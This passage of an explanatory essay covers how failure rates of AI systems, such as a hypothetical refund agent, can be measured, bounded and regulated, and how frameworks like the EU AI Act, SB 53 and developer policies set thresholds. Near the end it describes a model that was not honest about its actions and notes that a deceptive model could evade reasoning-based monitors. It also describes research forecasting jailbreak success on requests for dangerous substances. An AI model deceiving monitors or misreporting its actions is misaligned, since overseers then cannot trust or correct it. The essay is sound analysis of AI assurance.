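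Nuclear regulators take a stricter view. In 2024 the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that "currently no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They added that for most AI systems testing alone can't give significant assurance of safety, and that earlier results can quickly become obsolete when a system adapts to new data. Adelard similarly concluded, in a March 2026 report for the British regulator, that nobody can yet show that AI components are as reliable as conventional technology.

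Taken literally, the regulators' sentence is too strong. A tester can count how often the refund agent pays out on a particular forged receipt and get a good estimate of its failure rate on that receipt. The sentence is much more convincing about the chance that a component will fail in future use, across inputs that nobody can list. A reactor's fault tree requires that second kind of number.

### What a rate claim must include

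A claim about a failure rate is meaningful if another tester could repeat the count and know when the result stops applying. The table shows whether several claims about the refund agent meet these two conditions.

| Claim | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| "The agent fails once in 50,000 requests." | Nothing, until the retailer names the version, the requests and what counts as a failure |
| "It pays out in 30 per cent of runs with this forged receipt." | Useful for comparing versions, but not enough to predict losses |
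| "It overpaid in 20 of a million requests from September." | A sound record, but a forecast only if later requests are similar |
| "Attackers succeed once in 1,000 attempts." | Applies only to attackers with the same skill, knowledge and patience |
| "It is 99.9 per cent sure that this refund is correct." | Not a failure rate unless a count shows that such scores match the share of correct refunds |

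Adelard advises against relying on a model's confidence scores in operation, because there is little evidence that the scores match the model's chance of being right.

A usable claim about a failure rate has to specify how the rate was measured and what it covers. The retailer might state that it randomly sampled one million conversations from its September traffic, and that version 14 of the agent, with its normal settings and no memory of earlier conversations, proposed overpayments in 20 of them. It would add that ordinary code compared each proposal with what the customer was owed, once the order records were up to date, and that the sample included whatever fraud customers attempted that month. The figure would not cover tricks that nobody tried in September. It would stop applying when the retailer replaced version 14, or earlier if it gave the agent new tools or began selling a different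 kind of product.

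## How much failure-free testing is needed

The refund agent overpays often enough that the retailer can count 20 cases in a million conversations. Large wrongful payments should be so rare that a test of a million conversations will probably contain none. A test without failures still gives some information about the failure rate, but less than people tend to expect.

### The zero-failure bound

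Suppose each request leads to a large wrongful payment with probability p, whatever happened on earlier requests. The chance that n requests in a row pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The retailer wants n to be so large that a system this bad would rarely get through. If that chance may be at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, then:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95 per cent confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the retailer needs about 3/p tests without a failure. Supporting a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such tests, and supporting a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

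95 per cent confidence means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that a passing system is 95 per cent likely to have a failure rate below p, because that probability also depends on how reliable such systems usually are.

Showing that an aircraft meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, takes three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft. For the refund agent, the first event tree gave a rate of 2 large wrongful payments per 100 million requests. Supporting that figure takes 150 million requests without such a payment, or 150 days of traffic.

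An agent with exactly that rate would be expected to make three such payments in 150 days, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of making none. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, an agent would need a rate about 28 times lower than the one the retailer is trying to demonstrate. If the retailer allows for one failure from the start, the test takes 237 days instead of 150. If it extends the test only after seeing the failure, an agent with a rate of 2 in 100 million has a nearly 8 per cent chance of passing.

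The retailer also needs to notice every failure. If an AI judge catches only 80 per cent of them, the test must run for 188 days instead of 150. If the supplier replaces the model every month, the retailer sees only 30 million requests per version. That supports a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, which allows 36 large wrongful payments a year.

The bound does not hold if failures come in clusters. Suppose the retailer has fixed the repeated sofa refunds, so that large wrongful payments happen only while the cap is missing. With two outages in ten years, about 92 per cent of 150-day periods contain no outage. The agent would then pass the test at least 92 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, although its average failure rate is the same. Most likely, none of the 150 million requests would test what happens without the cap.

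### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are no more deadly, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

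A failure-free record is the minimum a developer could need, since even a very good car will eventually be in a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far the cars must drive before their death rate is known to within 20 per cent. The relative uncertainty in a count shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so the developer has to observe (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. They also asked how far the cars must drive to show that they are safer than people, if they really are 20 per cent safer.

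| Miles needed to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer, the required distance would rise from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. The benchmark also changes over time, since the American road death rate fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

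Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety before release by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. They recommended simulation and other methods alongside pilot projects, and rules that regulators can revise as evidence comes in. Their calculation uses a car's mileage but nothing else the developer knows about the car.

### Two results from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined whether such long tests could be avoided. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. A program that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this average to 114 years.

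Some engineers hoped to save time with reliability growth models, which use the improvement after each repair to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. After six repairs, one program's failure probability had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. If this trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For each of the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

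They also considered several versions of a program with a vote between them. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two of them would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A tester who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure and might conclude that they were independent. The system would then be about a thousand times less reliable than the tester believed.

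Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives an input only once a day, and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at their target falls to 1.3 years. Aircraft controls don't qualify, because they handle ten or more inputs a second. The refund agent partly qualifies, because the retailer can run thousands of copies at once. At one cent per conversation, 150 million test conversations would cost 1.5 million dollars. But no one can write 150 million conversations that resemble what customers will send.

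Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate, and revises it as evidence arrives. They took a prior meant to represent near ignorance, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is:

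P(no failure for a further t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. For the refund agent, 150 days without a large wrongful payment would give a 29 per cent chance of getting through the following year without one.

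Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers normally know something about a program before they test it. So they asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program had even odds of running for a million more. In their examples, the observer had to already give the program a 46 to 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours, so the test added almost nothing to the observer's confidence.

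A good record with earlier projects doesn't justify such a strong belief either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are.

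Repairing faults as they appear has diminishing returns. In one set of test data, the estimated mean time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. Testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures, so the remaining faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

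Littlewood and Strigini did not call such targets unreasonable, since even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure in 30 years. They held that a system might meet the target without anyone being able to know it. They preferred to design the system's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on such a low failure rate. They cite draft British guidelines under which nobody could ever assume that a nuclear plant's safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that 30,000 successful test demands can support. Daniels and Tudor point out that even the IEC 61508 standard describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to show this way.

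### Adding evidence from before the test

Most engineers can't state a complete prior, which would say how plausible every possible failure rate is, but they may be able to defend one or two statements, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the rate is below this figure". Conservative Bayesian inference works with such partial beliefs. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the analyst considers every prior that fits the stated evidence, updates each with the test results, and reports the most pessimistic result.

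Suppose the retailer wants to be 95 per cent sure that the agent's rate of large wrongful payments is at most b, or 2 in 100 million. From the design of the caps, its engineers are already confident to a degree θ that the rate is at most ε, which is ten times lower. They know nothing else. In the worst prior that fits, the good agent is only just as good as they claim, with a rate of ε, and the bad one is only just too bad, with a rate barely above b. This makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After n requests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most b is:

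θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

| Confidence before the test (θ) | Failure-free traffic needed |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 42 days |
| 70 per cent | 117 days |
| 50 per cent | 164 days |
| 10 per cent | 286 days |

Strong prior evidence reduces the test from 150 days to 42. Weak evidence makes it longer than the simple bound, partly because the retailer now wants a 95 per cent probability that the agent is good, which is a stronger claim than the simple bound supports. The engineers' prior confidence also has to be in a lower rate than the one the retailer wants to demonstrate. If they were 90 per cent sure only that the rate was at most 2 in 100 million, their confidence would stay at 90 per cent however long the test ran, because in the worst case a good agent's rate would be at that limit and a bad agent's just above it, and the test could not tell them apart.

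The reduction in testing is much too small for aviation. An engineer who was 90 per cent sure that a system failed at most once in ten billion hours would still need about 95,000 years of testing, instead of 342,000, to be 95 per cent sure that it failed at most once in a billion hours. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher describes reworking Kalra and Paddock's question in this way, asking what driving adds to the claims a developer could already make. The researcher considers this more realistic, because nobody would build an autonomous car without many precautions, but says that strong claims remain hard to prove.

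The table assumes that requests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures could make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if the prior evidence is weak and the tests may be correlated, a conservative analyst's confidence can eventually fall as successes accumulate.

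The refund agent, for example, might be a good one that fails rarely and at random, or a worse one that fails only during outages. Over a very long period, even the good agent should fail once or twice, while the worse one can go years without failing and then fail dozens of times in two days. An extremely long run of successes may therefore fit the worse agent better. More of the same testing won't show which agent the retailer has, but testing a copy of the system with the cap removed might.

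### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling turns such deliberate tests into an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. The tester chooses dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use, and then counts each failure for less. If p(x) is the share of input x in ordinary use, q(x) its share in the test, and f(x) the chance that the system fails on it, then:

P(failure) = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

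The tester draws inputs according to q, gives every failure the weight p(x) / q(x), and takes the average over all tests.

The refund agent's cap is missing for about 1 in 1,000 requests. Suppose the retailer runs a million requests through a copy of the system and removes the cap for half of them. Missing caps are then 500 times as common as in real use, so each failure counts for 1/500. If the event tree's figures are right, about ten wrongful payments get through, and the estimate is:

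10 × (1/500) / 1,000,000 = 2 in 100 million

Testing now takes one day's worth of requests instead of 150 days' worth. With only ten failures, the true figure could still be half the estimate or nearly double it.

The estimate depends on the weights. The retailer's figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from a guess about two outages in ten years, and if outages are three times as common, the true rate is three times the estimate. The test must also include every kind of failure at least occasionally. If the tester only switches off the cap, the test will miss the software update that disables both the cap and the clerk's rule.

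Feng and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to driving in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated cars around a self-driving car to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move when it was likely to matter. They used only those critical moments for training, because such a program learns very little from uneventful driving. In tests with a real car on a track among simulated traffic, the method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

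A speed-up of 1,000 would reduce 275 million miles to 275,000, if it applied to deaths as well as crashes. But to calculate the weights, the researchers need a model of how often ordinary drivers make each dangerous move. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many crashes the simulator produces. A danger outside the model, such as a pedestrian thrown into the lane by another car, gets no weight.

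### Rare outputs of small language models

Dangerous inputs are harder to find for a language model, because the tester may not know which messages cause the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of this problem in which they could check the answers. They fed random strings of tokens (words and pieces of words) to three very small models and asked how often each model would choose a given token as the next one.

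The researchers first measured each token's true frequency by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and each of eight kinds of text. They then picked tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion runs, and gave each method only about 65,000 runs to estimate those frequencies. Ordinary sampling with so few runs would almost always miss these tokens.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They worked out which input tokens push the model towards the target and chose those tokens more often. Two others recorded the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to values that would produce the target, without searching for an input that triggers it. One of these split each record into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 records into over four billion artificial ones.

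Importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still want to develop extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. If a harmful behaviour has a trigger that nobody can find, importance sampling is likely to estimate the behaviour's probability as zero.

The scoring of the methods matters too. Wu and Hilton used a penalty that depends on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

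p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 points for one ten times too high. Penalizing underestimates more heavily suits a safety test, but an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. To avoid this, each method's estimates were adjusted with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer with a real system would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this score with one that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They confirmed that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs. The recombining method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

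They also added a method that reaches a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, and a program can estimate each of those with a modest number of samples. At each stage, the program keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the target and makes varied copies of them. With underestimates and overestimates weighted about equally, this method beat the recombining one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. If underestimates are much worse, the recombining method could do better because it errs on the high side. A regulator and a product manager could therefore reasonably prefer different estimates of the same risk.

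All these results concern single tokens from tiny models that read random text. The extrapolation methods need only a sample of ordinary messages, but they assume a pattern in the model's internal values that may not hold in the extremes, where the rare failures are. Importance sampling needs the exact probability of each message it tries, which the retailer doesn't know for its customers' messages.

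### Extrapolating from the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-sized models and likewise needed only a sample of messages. Because a language model's answers vary, a message that fails to trick the model once may still succeed in one attempt in 1,000. They call a message's chance of success on each attempt its elicitation probability, and use it to measure how close the model comes to failing even when it never fails in the test.

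The most dangerous message in a large collection will usually be worse than the most dangerous one in a small collection. Jones and colleagues convert each message's probability p of causing a failure into a score, −ln(−ln p). They found that the highest score often rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of messages grows tenfold. They fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of messages the model will receive in use. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records.

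Suppose the most effective of 100 fraudulent messages tricks the refund agent once in 1,000 attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 does so once in 100. Each tenfold increase then shrinks the logarithm of the probability by a third:

| Number of messages | Chance that the most effective one works |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1 per cent |
| 10,000 | 5 per cent (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 13 per cent (forecast) |

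Many weak messages can also be dangerous together. If each of 100,000 messages has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

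The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so a few forecasts must have been far off. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers, looked for a key word, and correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst probability would exceed one half.

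The forecast depends on the messages in use coming from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues studied only what happens as the number of messages grows, and they say that real attackers may change their approach in response to the model. For example, a fraudster who reads about a successful trick online isn't drawing at random from the retailer's collection. The line may also bend beyond the range of the test, and ten points are too few to show whether it will. The largest increase they checked was about 1,000-fold, while going from 1,000 test messages to a year of the refund agent's traffic is a 365,000-fold increase.

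### Rates measured in use

After release, a developer can count failures in real conditions. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had recorded 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles. That was too little data to compare injuries or deaths with those of human drivers. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025.

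At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 98 reported injuries over that distance. That is enough to make a large difference easy to detect, and Waymo reported about 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. A difference in deaths is harder to detect, because human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.4 deaths. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had a 25 per cent chance of no deaths.

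Larger fleets make some of this testing practical. If each of the roughly 3,000 cars that Waymo had in early 2026 drives 100 miles a day, they cover 275 million miles in two and a half years. The 11 billion miles needed to show a 20 per cent reduction in deaths would still take about a century.

The comparison with human drivers is valid only if they and Waymo's cars drive on the same streets, in the same weather and at the same hours, and if police reports and company records include the same kinds of crashes. Waymo also updates its software, so the total combines the records of many versions. The record ended in September 2025, before the San Francisco blackout that December. Millions of ordinary miles provide little evidence about an event that affects hundreds of cars on one evening.

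Developers of language models can count failures in production traffic, the conversations real users have with a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's reasoning version was deceptive in 2.1 per cent of answers in conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic, compared with 4.8 per cent for an earlier model, o3. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described a way to get such figures before release, by removing the last answer from old conversations and having the new model write its own. Because the messages come from real users, the model is less likely to detect that it is being tested.

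Replaying September's million requests would give the retailer a fair estimate of common mistakes. If the replay produced no large wrongful payments, the zero-failure bound on their rate would be 3 in a million, which still allows more than 1,000 a year. The replay also assumes that customers would have written the same messages to the new agent. If the new version asks for a photograph of the broken sofa and the old one didn't, the recorded customer never sends one, and the rest of the conversation no longer fits. Replaying only the last answer avoids this problem, but it can't reveal mistakes that the new agent would make over several turns.

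## How regulators and AI developers combine the two parts

Someone has to decide whether the refund agent may run, using the retailer's list of failures that the design withstands and its estimate of how often the remaining combinations cause harm. The list and the estimate can support different decisions.

Suppose the retailer's board sets two conditions. No customer may receive more than 1,000 dollars that the retailer doesn't owe, even if any one safeguard fails, and the agent may make at most ten large wrongful payments a year. The board considers three designs. The first has only the original cap, which a program tests every hour. The other two add a second fixed limit and apply both limits to running totals. In the second design, one software release updates both limits, and a tenth of the outages disable both at once. In the third, separate teams update them.

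| Design | Most a customer can wrongly receive with one safeguard removed | Large wrongful payments a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cap, tested hourly | 999,999.99 dollars | 3 | Fails the fixed requirement |
| Two limits, updated together | 1,000 dollars | 13 | Fails the threshold |
| Two limits, updated separately | 1,000 dollars | 0.13 | Passes both |

The board rejects the first design although its estimate is well below ten, because a low probability doesn't exempt a design from a fixed requirement. The second design passes that requirement only because the analyst removed the limits one at a time. If the analyst had known about the shared release, they would have counted the loss of both limits as a single failure, as under the US reactor rules, and rejected the design at the first step. Even without knowing about it, they could still catch the problem in the estimate if they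 had records of how often similar limits fail together.

### Who sets the threshold

The retailer can choose ten payments a year because it bears the loss itself, but a reactor or a very capable AI model can harm people who had no say in the decision. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take their principle for such cases from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and society's decision-makers should judge whether it is acceptable.

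Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. European rules for automated vehicles do include a comparison with human drivers. That comparison is easier to defend for driving than for a model that does many different jobs, because human and automated drivers cause the same kind of harm on the same roads.

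A risk that meets a threshold may still need to be reduced. British safety law uses a principle called ALARP, under which a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the person responsible for a risk may stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Suppose a large wrongful payment costs the retailer 5,000 dollars. Updating the two limits separately prevents about 13 such payments a year, worth 65,000 dollars. If the separate updates cost 10,000 dollars a year, the retailer should make them even if the board would tolerate twenty payments. A third limit could save at most 650 dollars a year, so the retailer could reasonably decide against spending 50,000 dollars on one.

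This reasoning is hard to apply to the worst AI risks. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the harm to be weighed seems infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but it is hard to see how. If the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing its probability is disproportionate, so a developer could never stop reducing it. Someone therefore still has to decide what probability is low enough.

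Touzet and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers. In one of several options they present, developers would estimate the probability and size of harm, independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance before allowing a release. They say more firmly that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because a developer can argue that a system is safe without trying to list every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is.

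### Low risk and high confidence

The third design's estimate of 0.13 payments a year depends on the two limits being separate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that a safety case should establish both how safe the system is and how confident reviewers can be in that assessment. A reviewer who is 95 per cent confident in such assessments expects one in twenty to be wrong.

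The two judgments can be combined. Let a be the yearly harm if the argument is right, b the yearly harm if it is wrong, and x the probability that it is wrong:

expected harm = (1 − x) × a + x × b

For the third design, a is 0.13. If a hidden link always disabled both limits together, the design would be no better than the original single cap, so b is 131. At 95 per cent confidence, x is 0.05 and the expected number of large wrongful payments is about 6.7 a year, nearly all of which comes from the 5 per cent of doubt.

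The design still meets the board's limit of ten, but if the board lowered the limit to one, the reviewers would have to be 99.3 per cent confident instead of 92.5 per cent. Improving the design would hardly help, because even if a fell to zero, the 5 per cent of doubt would contribute as much as before. The retailer would do better to spend its money looking for hidden links.

For a general-purpose model, nobody knows b, so a cautious reviewer might assume that harm is certain if the argument is wrong. If the reviewer has 95 per cent confidence in a case that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, the case would then support only a claim that the chance is at most about 5 per cent. That assumption is harsh, since a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion. But it explains why Bloomfield and Rushby want confidence to rise with the stakes, and why they think that doing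 everyday checks more diligently won't be enough for systems that could do great harm.

Some safeguards improve safety much more than they improve confidence in that safety. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast a simple guard, which can improve both, with a second system that independently does the same job. The second system probably makes failures rarer, but it is hard to say by how much.

They also rank arguments by strength. A power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't hold enough of the necessary material. That argument is much stronger than an estimate that the material, if present, would be very unlikely to come together in the wrong way. Similarly, an argument that the refund agent can't exceed its payment limits is stronger than evidence that it seldom tries.

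Bloomfield and Rushby think the tests that AI developers mostly use, such as random trials and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, give very low confidence. One reason is that test results don't by themselves show how a system will behave in use. If an agent paid nobody wrongly in 1,000 test conversations, a reviewer still needs a theory of why those conversations represent the others before concluding that it will not pay customers wrongly. Bloomfield and Rushby would have reviewers write down each doubt, such as "one release might update both limits", and accept the case only when someone had refuted the doubt or knowingly accepted the remaining risk.

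### The European rules

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of duties for AI systems with a particular use and another for general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to address risks from both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The term covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. If it did, foreseeable misuse would clearly include a customer posing as a manager or a customer's own AI assistant filing the same claim forty times.

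Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand. They must also judge the remaining risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The Act therefore contains elements of both parts of a safety demonstration. But the provider chooses the thresholds and, for many kinds of system, checks its own compliance. The Act also sets no minimum effort for finding foreseeable misuse, so two providers could differ considerably in what misuse they treat as foreseeable. These duties have yet to take effect.

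A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Developers of the most capable models must instead assess "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public. They can show this by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may also comply in other ways, and the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules in August 2026.

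Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other risks. For each risk, they write scenarios, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

A signatory can do this without numbers, although it resembles the probabilistic part of a safety demonstration. An estimate may be a word such as "moderate". Developers must use the model's capabilities to define the levels that determine whether a risk is acceptable, and they may add risk estimates. A signatory can therefore comply without comparing a probability of harm with a limit.

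The quality of the modelling also depends on an undefined standard. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the Code will often require developers to use at least "the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no agreed state of the art in AI risk modelling. A regulator can object to a developer that does no modelling, but will find it harder to object to one whose modelling ignores the possibility of safeguards failing together.

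According to the law firm BCLP, signatories to the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market. Independent evaluators must also test the model, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two exceptions. A developer can skip this testing if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exception relies partly on similar benchmark scores, which are weak evidence about rare failures. Two versions of the refund agent could score the same on ordinary complaints but differ greatly in how they treat a forged receipt.

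### California's law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the technology site TensorFeed. It covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

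The definition sets a minimum size of harm but no maximum probability. Large developers set their own thresholds, publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce these risks, and must follow it. Before releasing a new model, they publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own rules, so developers take on less legal risk if they promise less.

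The definition also excludes harm spread across many incidents, because it requires a "single incident". A model whose mistakes killed one patient in each of sixty hospitals would not meet it. Bloomfield and Rushby warn about such cases because a minor risk can become intolerable when millions of people use the same system.

### What developers require of themselves

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company complies with the Californian law and the European Code. It covers models that OpenAI has released, as well as some that it uses only internally, which are covered for the risk that a model evades oversight. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that an older document, the Preparedness Framework, is the foundation of its approach and goes beyond the law in places.

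The 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical must also have such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, whereas a nuclear reactor's temperature limit does not depend on how other plants operate.

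OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September it proposed making safety cases for training new models as well as for releasing them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that this would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

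By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages, which are research, use by employees and release to the public, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. During training a model has no live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environment. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and that it accepts the delay in return for greater confidence.

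OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. This resembles the single-failure criterion, but OpenAI's reviewers judge whether the combined protections are "sufficient", whereas reactor analysts apply a fixed limit.

The layers may also share a cause of failure. OpenAI's monitors work partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and they are less reliable when that reasoning omits the model's intentions. A model that has learned to deceive would weaken two layers at once, its own good behaviour and the monitoring. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. OpenAI measures how easily its monitors can detect bad behaviour, which could help an analyst estimate how strongly the two layers depend on each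 other.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3 relies on published risk reports and drops the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. Like OpenAI's clause about competitors, this makes the acceptable risk depend partly on what other companies do.

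The table compares four of these frameworks.

| Framework | Who lists the failures | Must developers analyse combinations? | Are numbers required? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, including foreseeable misuse | No method prescribed | Yes, for tests | Often the provider itself |
| EU Code of Practice | Four risks fixed, the developer adds others | Routes to harm, by a method the developer chooses | No, words are allowed | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office |
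| California's SB 53 | The developer, within the legal definition | No method prescribed | No | The developer, with penalties for breaking its own rules |
| OpenAI's own rules | OpenAI | Reviewers consider the safeguards together | Not for acceptable risk | An internal group, company leaders and a board committee |

### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

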